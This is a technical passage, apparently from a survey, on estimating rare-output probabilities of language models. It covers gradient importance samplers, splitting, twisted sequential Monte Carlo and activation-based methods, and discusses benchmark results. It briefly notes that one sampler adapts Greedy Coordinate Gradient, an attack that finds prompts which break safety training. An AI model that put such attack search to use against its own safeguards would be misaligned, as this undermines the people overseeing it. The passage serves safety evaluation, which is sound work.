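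With discrete inputs, this can go wrong in a particular way. If some value happens not to occur in a batch, the fitted distribution gives it a probability of zero, and it can never come back. Chan and colleagues prevent this by adding b imaginary observations of every value. If an input has n possible values and the batch has N samples, the new probability of a value is

(N·v + b)/(N + b·n),

where v is its weighted share of the batch. They tested the correction on 50 inputs, each of which is 1 with probability 0.001 and otherwise 0. Ten of the inputs count double, 30 count once and ten don't count, and failure means a total of at least 6. The exact probability is 1.387 × 10⁻⁷. Without the correction, the estimates were 37.5% too low on average, although each run used about 20,000 evaluations of g. With b = 5, the average was within about 1% of the true value and the typical error of a run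 was 12%, after only 4,127 evaluations. Plain sampling would need about 480 million for the same accuracy. Too many imaginary observations are harmful, however, and with b = 500 the estimates were 75% too low on average.

This correction is much harder to apply to a vocabulary. Chan and colleagues warn that if an input has too many possible values, the guaranteed minimum probability, b/(N + b·n), becomes too small. With b = 5 and batches of 500, it is about 1% for an input with two values and 0.002% for one with 48,262. With 48,262 values, the imaginary observations would also outnumber the real ones by nearly 500 to 1, so the new distribution would be almost uniform over the vocabulary, regardless of the samples. One could instead base the imaginary observations on the original token frequencies, but important rare tokens would then remain rare.

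Dependence between the inputs is a separate difficulty. In the five-component network, component 3 fails with probability 0.001, so there is a 37% chance that it doesn't fail in any of the first 1,000 samples. If so, the uncorrected method misses failures involving component 3 in all later rounds. Chan and colleagues combined the correction with a mixture of several independent distributions, which can separately represent different ways the network fails. The average of their estimates was within half a percent of the true value, and individual estimates were typically off by 10%.

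A mixture needs many components to represent some kinds of dependence. Suppose failure requires the last two tokens to be the same, and all 1,000 tokens are equally likely. Then every token is also equally common in each position among the failing inputs, so the cross-entropy solution with independent tokens is the original distribution, which is no better than plain sampling. A mixture would need 1,000 components, one per token, to describe the failing inputs exactly.

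Splitting can work on discrete inputs too. Chan and colleagues tested their adaptive version of subset simulation on an event much like the ten-of-twenty one, in which at least 4 of 25 inputs must be 1 and each input is 1 with probability 0.001. The exact probability of the event is 1.24 × 10⁻⁸, nearly all of it divided equally among the 12,650 patterns with exactly four 1s. Their runs needed 82,300 evaluations on average for a typical error of 15%, while plain sampling needs 3.58 billion for the same error.

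The random walk in this test relied on states repeating often, which random token sequences hardly ever do. It proposes new states from the original distribution but leaves out those that earlier rounds discarded. With 25 inputs, the all-zero state has a probability of 97.5%, so leaving it out already removes most of the useless proposals. The walk becomes less efficient as the number of binary inputs grows, and with 100 inputs it accepted only about 0.2% of its proposals at the fourth level. With random token sequences, leaving out the ones already seen would make practically no difference.

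Ordinary text has no counterpart to the normal state that engineering networks usually have, in which every component works. That state can serve as an origin, which makes the number of failed components a meaningful distance.

### What can guide a search among tokens

Liu and colleagues show that a search over token sequences can be guided without a geometry of the inputs. They generate text only from the original language model, but regularly shift their sampling budget to the unfinished texts for which the model's internal signals suggest that the rare event is more likely. This made their estimates more efficient and reliable than those from plain sampling.

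The logit margin is another possible guide. It is a real number even though the inputs are discrete, so two different sequences will rarely have exactly the same margin, and the ties that spoil subset simulation on engineering networks are unlikely to be a problem. The margin is useful if sequences with a higher margin tend to be fewer token swaps away from failing ones. Nothing guarantees this, because the margin measures a difference in output scores, not the number of swaps needed. A sequence with a margin of −0.1 may need ten swaps before the model outputs the target, while one with a margin of −6 may need only one.

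In the worst case, the margin gives no guidance until every required token is in place. Suppose the model outputs the target only after one particular three-token phrase, and two correct tokens have no more effect than none. With 1,000 equally likely tokens, the phrase has a probability of 10⁻⁹ at a given position, and splitting has no intermediate levels to use. A trained network may well respond slightly to part of the phrase, but that has to be tested.

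A language model also has a continuous space close to its input. It first replaces each token with an embedding, a learned vector that has 512 numbers in Wu and Hilton's models. Tokens with similar uses often have similar embeddings, so the distance between embeddings can be more informative than the number of changed positions. At least in models like Wu and Hilton's, the rest of the network is a smooth function of these vectors, so it has a gradient.

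But the inputs occupy only isolated points of this space. Imagine a vocabulary of three tokens whose embeddings are single numbers, 0, 1 and 5, and suppose that the margin is

m(e) = 0.5 − (e − 2)².

The margins of the three tokens are −3.5, −0.5 and −8.5, so the model never outputs the target and the failure probability is zero. A search that can use any value of e will still find failures between 1.29 and 2.71. The failure nearest to the first token is at 1.29, and rounding it to the closest token gives 1, which is safe. With 48,262 tokens in 512 dimensions, nearly all of the space also contains no tokens. Distance from a given embedding doesn't indicate how probable a token is, so there is no particular reason to expect the failing point nearest to a starting token to be likely.

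The interval map assigns every value of the Gaussian variable to a real token and gives each token the right probability, but neighbouring tokens are unrelated. Tokens with neighbouring embeddings may well be related, but most points between embeddings are not tokens and have no probability.

Gradients can help without leaving the real tokens. Write the token in position i as a one-hot vector, a list of V numbers with a 1 in the place of that token and 0 everywhere else. The gradient of the target's logit z_t with respect to this vector has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. If position i holds token v, Wu and Hilton use these entries to approximate the effect of replacing it with token w:

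change in z_t ≈ (entry for w) − (entry for v).

One gradient calculation gives a prediction of how the logit would change for every possible swap of a single token, or about 1.25 million swaps for a sequence of 26 tokens. Testing them all directly would take one run of the model per swap. The predictions are good if the logit is close to linear in the embedding all the way from the original token to its replacement.

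Often that distance is too large. In the three-token example, the slope of the margin at the first token is 4. The linear prediction is −3.5 + 4 = 0.5 for the second token and −3.5 + 20 = 16.5 for the third. Both predictions are positive, so either swap should make the model output the target, and the third token should be by far the better choice. But neither swap works, and the third token has the lowest margin of the three.

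Interactions between tokens cause errors even when each single prediction is exact. Suppose that the target's logit is 1 if the last two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. With a and b for their one-hot vectors, one way for a network to compute this is

z_t = Σ a_v · b_v, summed over all tokens v.

If the text ends in "cat dog", the gradient correctly predicts that changing either "cat" to "dog" or "dog" to "cat" will raise the logit by 1. It also predicts that making both changes will raise the logit by 2, but the text then ends in "dog cat" and the logit is still 0. For the three-token phrase, the corresponding formula is a product of three entries, so its gradient is zero until two of the tokens are in place.

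The gradient also depends on the text at which one takes it. At "cat dog", the gradient for the first of the two positions is b, which singles out "dog". The average gradient over random texts with 1,000 equally likely tokens is 0.001 for every token, so it favours no token. Wu and Hilton built two importance samplers on these gradients. One averages the gradients over many sequences, and the other recalculates them for each sequence it visits.

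## How well do methods that search for failing inputs work on tokens?

In a 2024 benchmark, two importance samplers that search for failing inputs gave better estimates than competing methods on small language models. In a later test, both often returned exactly zero for the rarest outputs. For some events, no search can succeed, even though the probability is easy to state.

### Tilting a token distribution

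In the ten-of-twenty example, where failure takes at least ten tokens from the set S, raising the probability of S from 0.05 to 0.5 in every position made 59% of the draws fail. This is a case of exponential tilting. Each token v in position i gets a score s_i(v), and its new probability is proportional to

p_i(v) · exp(s_i(v)/T),

where T is a constant called the temperature. If the tokens in S have a score of 1 and all others have a score of 0, tilting multiplies the odds of S by exp(1/T). The odds have to rise from 1:19 to 1:1, which takes a temperature of 1/ln 19, or about 0.34.

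The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on the temperature. At T = 1, the probability of S rises only to 0.125, and about one draw in 19,000 fails. At T = 0.2, it rises to 0.89 and practically every draw fails, but most draws contain far more than ten tokens from S. Inputs with exactly ten, which account for 95% of the failure probability, turn up only once in 51,000 draws. A run of 65,536 draws has a 28% chance of including none of them, and the estimate is then about a twentieth of the true value, even though practically every draw fails. One precaution is to draw from a mixture of several tilted distributions, which Dorman and colleagues note is often called umbrella sampling.

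### Two samplers that use gradients

With a trained network, nobody knows in advance which tokens belong in S. Wu and Hilton take the scores from the gradient of the target's logit z_t. Their first method is independent token gradient importance sampling (ITGIS). It gives each token the average of its gradient entries,

s_i(v) = E_q[∂z_t/∂x_{i,v}],

where x_{i,v} is the entry for token v in the one-hot vector of position i, and q is the tilted distribution. Since q depends on the scores and the scores depend on q, the method alternates between them. It starts with all scores at zero, so that q is the original distribution. In each of 256 rounds it draws 256 inputs from the current q, averages their gradients, and blends the result with the gradients from earlier rounds, each round counting 0.9 times as much as the next. The new scores define the next q. Every batch also yields an importance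 sampling estimate, and the final answer is the mean of all 256.

If each token from S raises the target's logit by the same amount, the gradient identifies S in the first round, and ITGIS reaches the tilt described above. ITGIS does badly when the effect of one token depends on another. For example, when the last two tokens have to match, the average gradient favours no token.

Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling (MHIS) deals with this by tilting whole sequences:

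q(x) = p(x) · exp(z_t(x)/T) / Z, with Z = E_p[exp(z_t(x)/T)].

There is no direct way to draw from this q, so MHIS uses a random walk. Each step has three parts:

1. Pick a random position i and compute the gradient of z_t there.
2. Draw a replacement token w with probability proportional to p_i(w) · exp(g_w/T), where g_w is the gradient entry for w.
3. Move to the new sequence x′ with probability min(1, r), where r = q(x′)φ(x|x′) / [q(x)φ(x′|x)] and φ(x′|x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. Otherwise stay at x.

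The unknown Z cancels in r. The third part also corrects for the gradient's wrong predictions, so they can slow the walk but don't change the distribution it eventually follows. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding prompts that break a model's safety training. They point out that any such attack can become an importance sampler if you can compute the weights.

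For example, an input might have two tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000, with a target logit of 10 if they match and 0 if they don't. At T = 1, the gradient at "cat dog" multiplies the weight of "dog" in the first position by exp(10), or about 22,000. "Dog" then outweighs the other 999 tokens combined, so the proposal is "dog" 96% of the time. The walk is at a matching pair for 96% of its steps, although matching pairs have a probability of 0.1% under the original distribution, and it moves to a new pair about every 50 steps.

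To turn the recorded sequences into a probability, MHIS needs Z after all. It uses the fact that Z is also 1/E_q[exp(−z_t(x)/T)], which the same sequences can estimate. The final estimate is then a ratio,

P(failure) ≈ Σ exp(−z_t(x)/T) over failing sequences / Σ exp(−z_t(x)/T) over all sequences.

(The paper's pseudocode inverts the weights, but the formulas in its text give this ratio.) The largest terms in the denominator come from ordinary inputs with a low target logit, which the walk rarely visits. If it visits too few of them, the estimate is too high. According to Wu and Hilton, how Z was estimated made little difference in practice, because most of the error came from elsewhere.

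Both methods favour inputs with a high target logit, even when another token's logit has risen further, because neither uses the margin.

### The 2024 benchmark

Wu and Hilton tested these methods on three published transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers, trained on web text and Python code. They used eight input distributions, all with independent tokens. For each model and distribution, they ran 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, and recorded how often each token was the output. From the tokens with a reference probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ they picked 256 at random as targets. (For hexadecimal inputs, the 2-layer and 4-layer models had only 159 and 135 such tokens, so they used them all.)

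Each method could run the model about 65,536 times per target. MHIS got 50% more runs to cover the early part of its walks, which it discards. With the basic budget, plain sampling would estimate the probability as zero about half of the time for a target at 10⁻⁵ and more than 99% of the time for one at 10⁻⁷. The researchers chose the temperatures using 100 easier tokens, with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. They developed the methods on four of the distributions and finalized every detail before testing on the other four, where the results were similar.

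Wu and Hilton compared the search methods with two methods that extrapolate from ordinary samples without searching for failing inputs. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) recombines parts of the network's activations, and Gaussian logit difference (GLD) fits a bell curve to the margin. They used the best constant guess for each distribution in place of plain sampling. The table gives the average loss, which is zero for perfect estimates. They computed it after adjusting each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the reference values.

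| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both search methods beat both extrapolation methods at every size, and GLD was hardly better than a constant. On the 4-layer model, MHIS was typically off by a factor of about 5, compared with about 14 for the constant.

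ITGIS was the better search method on the smallest model, MHIS was better on the largest, and the two were nearly equal on the 2-layer model. Wu and Hilton believe that larger models are harder to approximate with linear functions and respond more to combinations of tokens. The results for individual distributions only partly support this. The next table shows losses averaged over the three models and lists the four development distributions first.

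| Input distribution | Tokens | GLD | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal characters | 33 | 2.45 | 2.40 | 2.34 | 1.66 |
| Capitalised parts of Python names | 33 | 2.33 | 2.26 | 1.74 | 2.13 |
| Python tokens, ending in a colon | 34 | 2.76 | 1.95 | 1.88 | 1.37 |
| Python tokens, starting with "if" | 34 | 2.39 | 1.63 | 1.32 | 1.21 |
| "He screamed:" or "She screamed:", then capitals | 21 | 2.61 | 2.28 | 1.82 | 1.80 |
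| English words | 26 | 2.22 | 1.39 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Spanish text | 25 | 2.44 | 1.63 | 1.47 | 2.22 |
| Letter and word pairs | 29 | 2.39 | 2.33 | 1.58 | 0.94 |

The best support for their explanation comes from the letter and word pairs. These prompts list random words in the form "A for American R for Return" and end with a random letter followed by "for". A model that has learned to continue such a list has to combine the final letter with the earlier pairs. As the models grew from 1 to 4 layers, the loss of ITGIS on these prompts rose from 0.80 to 2.30, while that of MHIS fell from 1.23 to 0.55. The pattern was reversed on English words, where MHIS did better on the smallest model and ITGIS did better on the other two. On Spanish text, MHIS did worse than both ITGIS and QLD at every size.

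The chosen temperatures also show where the averaged gradient stopped being useful. For ITGIS on the 4-layer model, the temperatures were between 0.45 and 1 for six distributions, but 3.34 for the letter and word pairs and 5, the highest value tried, for hexadecimal characters. Temperatures this high change the original distribution much less. On these two distributions, ITGIS was only slightly better than a constant estimate.

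Search also takes a lot of compute when there are many targets, because ITGIS and MHIS need new samples for each one. QLD can use the same 65,536 samples for all 256 targets.

### Zero estimates in the later test

Parulekar and Liu repeated the benchmark in 2026 with the same models, distributions and temperatures. They found that ITGIS and MHIS often returned exactly zero for the rarest targets, because none of the inputs the methods tried produced the target. Much of this was not visible in the original scores, because the fitted curve replaced every zero with a small positive number chosen using the reference values.

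Without this adjustment, the ranking changed. Under a loss that penalises over- and underestimates about equally, the average losses for the 4-layer model were 47 for QLD, 380 for MHIS and 707 for ITGIS, and QLD also had a much lower loss on the smaller models. However, Parulekar and Liu had also corrected an error in the QLD code, which improved its results, and the size of the penalty for a zero depends on a constant that they had to choose. Search methods could still perform best where they found enough failing inputs. For the letter and word pairs on the 2-layer model, ITGIS had the lowest loss of any method they tested, including their own.

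An ITGIS estimate is correct on average, so if most runs for a rare target return zero, the others must be far too high.

### Events that no search can find

A larger budget would remove some of these zeros, but not all. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a function that scrambles any input into 256 bits, and changing one character of the input changes about half of them. No publicly known method finds an input with a given hash much faster than trying inputs at random, which would take around 10⁷⁷ attempts. But the probability of any particular hash is easy to estimate if the hashes behave like random numbers. It is 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

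This reasoning requires many more inputs than hashes. If D draws 26 tokens evenly from a vocabulary of 48,262, there are about 2⁴⁰⁴ inputs, or 2¹⁴⁸ for each hash, and the estimate should be extremely accurate. With ten tokens there are only about 2¹⁵⁶ inputs, far fewer than the 2²⁵⁶ hashes. Most hashes then have a probability of exactly zero, and 2⁻²⁵⁶ is correct only as an average over all hashes.

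The example holds even when the probability isn't absurdly small. The chance that a hash begins with 40 zeros is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹³, so a search would need about a trillion attempts to find one such input. Splitting is no better. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary of the benchmark by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did the work, notes that splitting still has to find failing inputs.

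A trigger without partial credit, such as the three-token phrase with a probability of 10⁻⁹, causes the same trouble in a much simpler model. Splitting has no intermediate levels to use, and the gradient samplers can fail too. Suppose the phrase must appear at a fixed position in a 20-token input, where it raises the target's logit from 0 to 10, and the network computes the logit as a product. The gradient is then nonzero only when at least two of the three tokens are correct. Only three inputs in a million meet this condition, so about four in five ITGIS runs never sample one. In the rest, averaging over a batch of 256 makes the signal too weak to matter. MHIS at T = 1 would find the phrase in about one run in a hundred, and would then typically return more than 100 times the true probability. In all other runs it would return zero.

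Now suppose that each correct token raises the logit by the same amount, but the model still outputs the target only when all three are present. A tilt can raise the probability of drawing each correct token from 0.001 to 0.5. One draw in eight then contains the whole phrase, and each of those draws has a weight of 8 × 10⁻⁹. About 700 draws give an error of 10%, while plain sampling would need a hundred billion. The failing inputs and their probability are the same in both models, and only the response to incomplete phrases differs. How often trained networks raise the logit for incomplete phrases is an open question. The zeros in the benchmark show only that 65,536 guided draws were often too few.

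### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

ITGIS and MHIS are fairly simple search methods. ARC says twisted sequential Monte Carlo might have beaten them, but didn't try it because they were more interested in methods that work without a search. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues developed the method for text that a model writes in response to a fixed prompt, in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024).

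The algorithm works on many unfinished texts at once and adds one token at a time to each. After every token it gives each text a weight, then copies texts with high weights and drops some of those with low ones. The weights come from a twist function ψ, which scores how promising an unfinished text is:

w = [p(next token) / q(next token)] · ψ(text with the new token) / ψ(text without it).

Here p is the original model's distribution for the next token, and q is the distribution the algorithm samples it from. At the last token, the new ψ is replaced by 1 if the finished text fails and 0 if it doesn't. To get the estimate, the algorithm averages the weights at each step and multiplies these averages together. The estimate is correct on average for any positive ψ, but a poor ψ can make single runs useless.

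The ideal ψ is the probability that an input will fail, given its tokens so far. In the ten-of-twenty example, this probability after ten tokens is 6 × 10⁻⁵ if five of them are from S, and 10⁻¹³ if none are. An algorithm using these probabilities would concentrate on the inputs more likely to fail halfway through generating them. The ideal ψ also handles failures that depend on a combination of tokens. If an input fails when its last two tokens match, the ideal ψ makes the algorithm choose a matching last token every time, with a weight of 0.001, so a single draw gives the exact probability of failure.

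Nobody has the ideal ψ for a real model. Yang and colleagues observe that its value before the first token is the failure probability, so computing that value would already solve the problem. Learning an approximation is also hard, because ordinary sampling yields only one failing text per 1/p attempts. Zhao and colleagues train a network to raise ψ for the beginnings of failing texts and lower it for beginnings to which the current ψ gives too much weight. When there are no failing texts to start from, they use the sampler's own weighted output instead.

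They tested this on a small model that writes children's stories. The event was a story that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic, which ordinary sampling can take hundreds of thousands of attempts to produce. Importance sampling from the original model generally found no such story. With a learned ψ, copying and dropping texts eventually gave accurate estimates, and also using ψ to choose the next token required orders of magnitude fewer samples. In another experiment, they replaced the yes-or-no event with the classifier's probability, which serves as an informative g and gave the training a smoother signal.

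Zhao and colleagues also give a way to check the estimate. Its logarithm is too low on average, but if the algorithm includes a known failing text and never drops it, the logarithm is too high on average. The true value lies between the two averages, so the range is narrow when they are close. The known text has to be drawn at random from all failing texts, in proportion to their probability, so a text that a search happened to find doesn't qualify.

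Liu and colleagues compared twisted sequential Monte Carlo with their own splitting method. For one toxic-story prompt, the reference probability was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ and each run used 14,336 samples. The twisted method averaged 1.37 × 10⁻⁵, close to the reference, but 12.5% of its runs returned zero. For the splitting method, everything depended on how it grouped unfinished stories:

| Grouping of unfinished stories | Average estimate | Runs returning zero | Efficiency relative to plain sampling |
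|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| By toxicity so far | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| By the model's activations, later by toxicity | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9% | 2.16 |

Plain sampling with the same budget would return zero about 84% of the time, so splitting on a meaningless score was worse than not splitting. Grouping stories by how toxic they were so far made 97% of the finished stories toxic, but it was less efficient than plain sampling. As with the overtilted distribution, finding many failures did not guarantee a good estimate. The best version in the comparison, shown in the last row, was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling.

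The twisted method did much worse on Llama-3.1-8B. For a request about illegal goods, 0.25% of the model's ordinary answers were harmful. Plain sampling would find two or three harmful answers in 1,024, but the twisted method found none in any of its five runs. Its estimates for two other requests were 54% and 79% too low. These figures come from the developers of a rival method, and more training might have produced a better ψ. Still, the twisted method can evidently miss failures that plain sampling would find when ψ is badly learned.

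The twisted method doesn't help with the hash or the three-token phrase either. The ideal ψ for the phrase is easy to write down, but the algorithm would have to find the phrase before it could learn ψ from samples.

### What smooth benchmarks could have revealed

Some of these weaknesses would show up on textbook engineering problems. Tilting a Gaussian with a linear score shifts its mean, so an engineering version of ITGIS would move the sampling distribution along the average gradient. On the two-dimensional hyperbola problem, where failure means that u₁u₂ is at least 8, the average gradient at the start is zero, so the distribution stays centred on the origin. If noise moves it towards one branch, it misses the other.

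Testers can also use smooth problems to detect estimates that are right on average but wrong in most runs, if they repeat each run many times, as Kanjilal and Bect did. In these problems, a Gaussian centred too far beyond the failure boundary is a direct counterpart to an overtilted sampler.

Triggers that give no partial credit are harder for a benchmark to imitate. Breitung's logistic function shows that a smooth g can be nearly flat where the search begins, but it slopes near the boundary, and the search can detect that slope once a sample lands close enough. The yes-or-no functions and the black swan are better tests, and neither is smooth. No one could have predicted from any of these problems how often the two samplers would return zero on a transformer, or that their order would change between one layer and four, because those results depend on what the networks had learned.

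The textbook problems include nothing like the hash. When a problem has a simple formula for g, anyone can work out a failing input from it. For example, if g(x) = 5 − x, then x = 6 fails. Such a problem can't separate a method's ability to estimate a probability from its ability to find a failure, because finding a failure is never hard. With the hash, we know the probability of failure but don't know a failing input, and a method that relies on search returns zero however well it did on the textbook problems.

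## Can a usable geometry be found in the network's activations?

The hash example shows why we need a method that can estimate the probability of an output without finding an input that produces it. The two extrapolation methods in the 2024 benchmark, QLD and GLD, aim to do this, and QLD works with the network's activations. Activations are vectors of real numbers, so a method can again use distances, directions and small steps. But nobody knows how the activations are distributed, so each method has to make an assumption about it.

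### The failure region in the last layer

In Wu and Hilton's models, each token's logit is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers in the last activation, v. For each other token i, the activations that give the target t a higher logit than i lie on one side of a flat boundary. The model outputs t if this holds for all 48,261 other tokens, so the failure region S is what remains of the activation space after 48,261 straight cuts. S is therefore convex, which means that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

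Engineers rarely know a failure region as well as this one, where g has an exact formula that takes one matrix multiplication to compute. The region is also convex, so it has only one point nearest the origin and no competing design points like the four in Breitung's function.

The difficulty has moved from g to the distribution, because v follows whatever distribution the earlier layers make of random tokens.

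### Quadratic logit decomposition

QLD estimates the probability of S in five steps:

1. Run the model on n = 65,536 random inputs and record the activations v.
2. Whiten them. With μ for their mean and Σ for their covariance matrix, find a matrix A such that AAᵀ = Σ, and set u = A⁻¹(v − μ).
3. Find the shortest whitened vector that makes the model output t, and let d be the vector of length 1 in the same direction.
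4. Split each u into a part along d, a = (d·u)d, and the remainder, b = u − a.
5. Combine every a with every b and report the fraction of the n² sums that lie in S.

The last step covers about 4.3 billion combinations, but it is fast. Because S is convex, the values of a that work with a given b form a single interval, so the algorithm only has to count the sorted values inside it.

The shortest vector in step 3 is defined in the same way as the design point, except that whitened activations replace standard normal inputs. Wu and Hilton describe it as the most likely activation that yields t if activations are Gaussian. They find it by repeatedly moving a point to the nearest place that satisfies one of the inequalities it violates, and shrinking it by 1% whenever it lies in S. The coding error that Parulekar and Liu corrected was in this search and made it wrongly reject some points close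 to the boundary.

QLD needs only the direction of the design point, whereas the first-order method needs its distance β. Suppose there are just two whitened coordinates, which are independent Gaussians, and the model outputs the target if u₁ ≥ 3 and u₂ ≥ 3. The probability is Φ(−3)², or 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, and plain sampling with 65,536 inputs returns zero about 89% of the time. If QLD splits the samples along the first axis, about 88 of them have u₁ ≥ 3 and another 88 or so have u₂ ≥ 3. Pairing each sample in the first group with each in the second gives about 7,800 successes and an error of 15%.

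The nearest point of S, however, is the corner (3, 3), at a distance of 4.24. The first-order estimate from this point, Φ(−4.24), is six times too high because it counts everything beyond a line through the corner. If QLD splits along this diagonal, a combination can succeed only if some sample extends at least 4.24 units along it, and in almost half of all runs no sample does. With a single flat boundary, the first-order method would be exact, but only a would matter, so QLD would give the same answer as plain sampling.

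Wu and Hilton note that if the two parts, a and b, contribute equally to the output, QLD needs only about p^(−1/2) samples, or 10,000 for a probability of 10⁻⁸. But b has 511 of the 512 dimensions and would usually dominate, so they wanted an especially important direction for a. They settled on the shortest vector after trying several others.

### Uncorrelated but not independent

Step 5 treats a and b as independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated. For Gaussian vectors, removing the correlations also makes the coordinates independent (*A general framework for data-driven uncertainty quantification under complex input dependencies*, 2017).

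In the two-coordinate example, suppose u₂ equals u₁ or −u₁ with equal probability. Both coordinates are still Gaussian and uncorrelated, but they exceed 3 together with probability Φ(−3)/2, or 6.7 × 10⁻⁴, so an estimate that assumes independence is 370 times too low. The estimate can also be too high. If some inputs give a large u₁ and others give a large u₂, but none gives both, the true probability is zero, but the recombined samples still include successes.

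Even a nonzero correlation gives little information about extremes. The same engineering paper models six loads on a truss in two ways, both with a rank correlation of 0.135 between the first load and each of the others. In one model, when the first load is extreme, each other load has about a 12% chance of being extreme too, however high the threshold. In the other, which uses a Gaussian form of dependence, that chance falls towards zero as the threshold rises.

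QLD's errors in the benchmark were mostly overestimates, and Parulekar and Liu found that the errors were largest for the rarest targets. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD a much larger sample budget, its performance improved at first but then levelled off, still behind the search methods. They conclude that the independence assumption is the limiting factor, since enough samples would eliminate errors from an unequal split.

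### A bell curve for the margin

GLD doesn't use the geometry of the activations. For each sampled input, it records the target's logit minus the highest logit. It then treats this difference as Gaussian and calculates the probability that it reaches zero. If the mean is −12 and the standard deviation is 2.5, zero is 4.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the estimate is Φ(−4.8), or 8 × 10⁻⁷. The formula Wu and Hilton used is similar but has four adjustable constants, which they fitted to the reference probabilities.

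GLD probably did poorly in the benchmark partly because its estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the tail. The Student-t distribution looks similar to a Gaussian near its centre but has heavier tails, especially when its degrees of freedom, ν, are small. Replacing the Gaussian with a Student-t with ν = 5 and the same mean and standard deviation would raise the estimate a thousandfold, to 8 × 10⁻⁴. *Out-of-Vocabulary Sampling Boosts Speculative Decoding* (2025) found that logits follow a Student-t more closely than a Gaussian. This finding is about logits, not the margin of a single token, but it doesn't support the Gaussian assumption.

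### Splitting on image classifiers

Splitting doesn't need a formula for the tail, and it had already worked on trained networks with continuous inputs. Webb and colleagues tested it on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had formally checked 500 properties of this network and found that 172 could be violated and 328 could not. Splitting classified all 500 correctly, with 10,000 inputs per level and 1,000 random-walk steps between levels. Plain sampling with ten billion inputs missed eight of the 172. A typical splitting run took three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling.

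The method also agreed with plain sampling on image classifiers, including one with about two million parameters, wherever failures were common enough to check. It needed more random-walk steps to reach similar accuracy on images with four times as many input values. Webb and colleagues suggested that gradients could make these steps more efficient.

When no input can fail, the original algorithm would keep raising the level forever, so they stop it and return zero once the estimate falls below a chosen minimum. A positive estimate from their method always comes with an input that fails. This is possible because they chose the input distribution themselves, usually uniform noise around an image, and the random walk moves among valid inputs.

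### Splitting among activations

Parulekar and Liu's method, gradient activation adaptive multilevel splitting (GA-AMLS), applies the same algorithm to activations. They take the activation just before the model's final normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard length. QLD recombines vectors after this step, and the results generally have the wrong length.

GA-AMLS starts with 2,000 whitened activations from real inputs. It scores each one by its logit margin, which it computes by undoing the whitening and applying the model's final normalisation and output weights. Each level is the 60th percentile of the current scores, and the random walk takes 900 steps between levels. About 40% of the activations pass each level, so the algorithm needs about 23 levels to reach a probability of 10⁻⁹.

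The steps need a probability density π for the whitened activations. Parulekar and Liu assume that all 512 coordinates are independent and that each follows a Student-t distribution with ν = 5. The walk proposes

u′ = u + h·∇log π(u) + √(2h)·ξ,

where h is the step size and ξ is standard Gaussian noise. It then accepts or rejects u′ in such a way that, apart from the restriction to the current level, it follows π. For this Student-t distribution, the gradient in each coordinate is −6u/(5 + u²). At u = 10 it pulls the walk back towards the centre with a strength of 0.57, while a Gaussian would pull with a strength of 10. Unusually large values can therefore survive from one level to the next.

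GA-AMLS uses the gradient of the assumed distribution, not of the margin, so the gradient doesn't point towards the target. Only the rising levels push the activations in that direction. Gradients still helped in the tuning experiments, where a plain random walk had a median loss 2.10 times as high despite taking twice as many steps. In engineering, *Stein Variational Rare Event Simulation* (2023) also uses gradients of the system model itself to reach the rare event faster, in problems with up to 1,500 inputs. Differentiating the margin in the last layer would take little compute, so GA-AMLS leaves part of the available geometry unused.

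The next table compares the two activation methods. Spreads are standard deviations of the base-10 logarithm of the estimate or its error, so a spread of 1 means a factor of 10. The loss penalises overestimates and underestimates about equally.

| | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error | too high, especially for the rarest targets | close to zero on average, but some estimates are far too low |
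| Spread across targets | 0.6 to 1.8 | 0.7 to 3.1 |
| Typical spread between runs | at most 0.04 | at most 0.10 |
| Average loss with 1, 2 and 4 layers | 67, 54, 47 | 17, 51, 28 |
| Time per target, 2-layer model | 1.3 seconds | 408 seconds |

GA-AMLS had the lower average loss on all three models, though only barely on the two-layer model. QLD does better if underestimates count for much more than overestimates. Each method gives nearly the same answer every time it runs, even when that answer is wrong by a factor of 100, so repeating a run doesn't reveal the error.

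Both also gave nonzero estimates in most of the cases where ITGIS and MHIS estimated zero. But GA-AMLS used more computation, with about 40 times as many arithmetic operations as MHIS on the 2-layer model. The search methods would probably have found more failing inputs with that much more computation.

### How the assumed distribution changes the answer

When Parulekar and Liu replaced the Student-t with a Gaussian, the median tuning loss rose by a factor of 5.12. They also tested different values of ν with the 2-layer model, on 12 targets for each of three input distributions. The choice of ν made little difference on Python tokens and English words, but on hexadecimal characters the method worked only with some values. The table shows how many of the 12 hexadecimal targets received an estimate at least 1,000 times too low.

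| Degrees of freedom | Variance of a standard Student-t | Severe underestimates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 of 12 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1 of 12 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 6 of 12 |
| Infinite (Gaussian) | 1 | 11 of 12 |

Parulekar and Liu conclude that heavy tails are essential, but the middle column suggests another explanation. Whitened activations have a variance of 1, while the printed algorithm uses a standard Student-t, whose variance is 5/3 when ν = 5. If the experiments did the same, lowering ν made the whole distribution wider as well as making its tails heavier. Width alone can have a large effect, since raising a Gaussian's variance from 1 to 5/3 makes an event originally at 4.8 standard deviations about 130 times as likely. Testing a Gaussian with variance 5/3 would separate the two effects.

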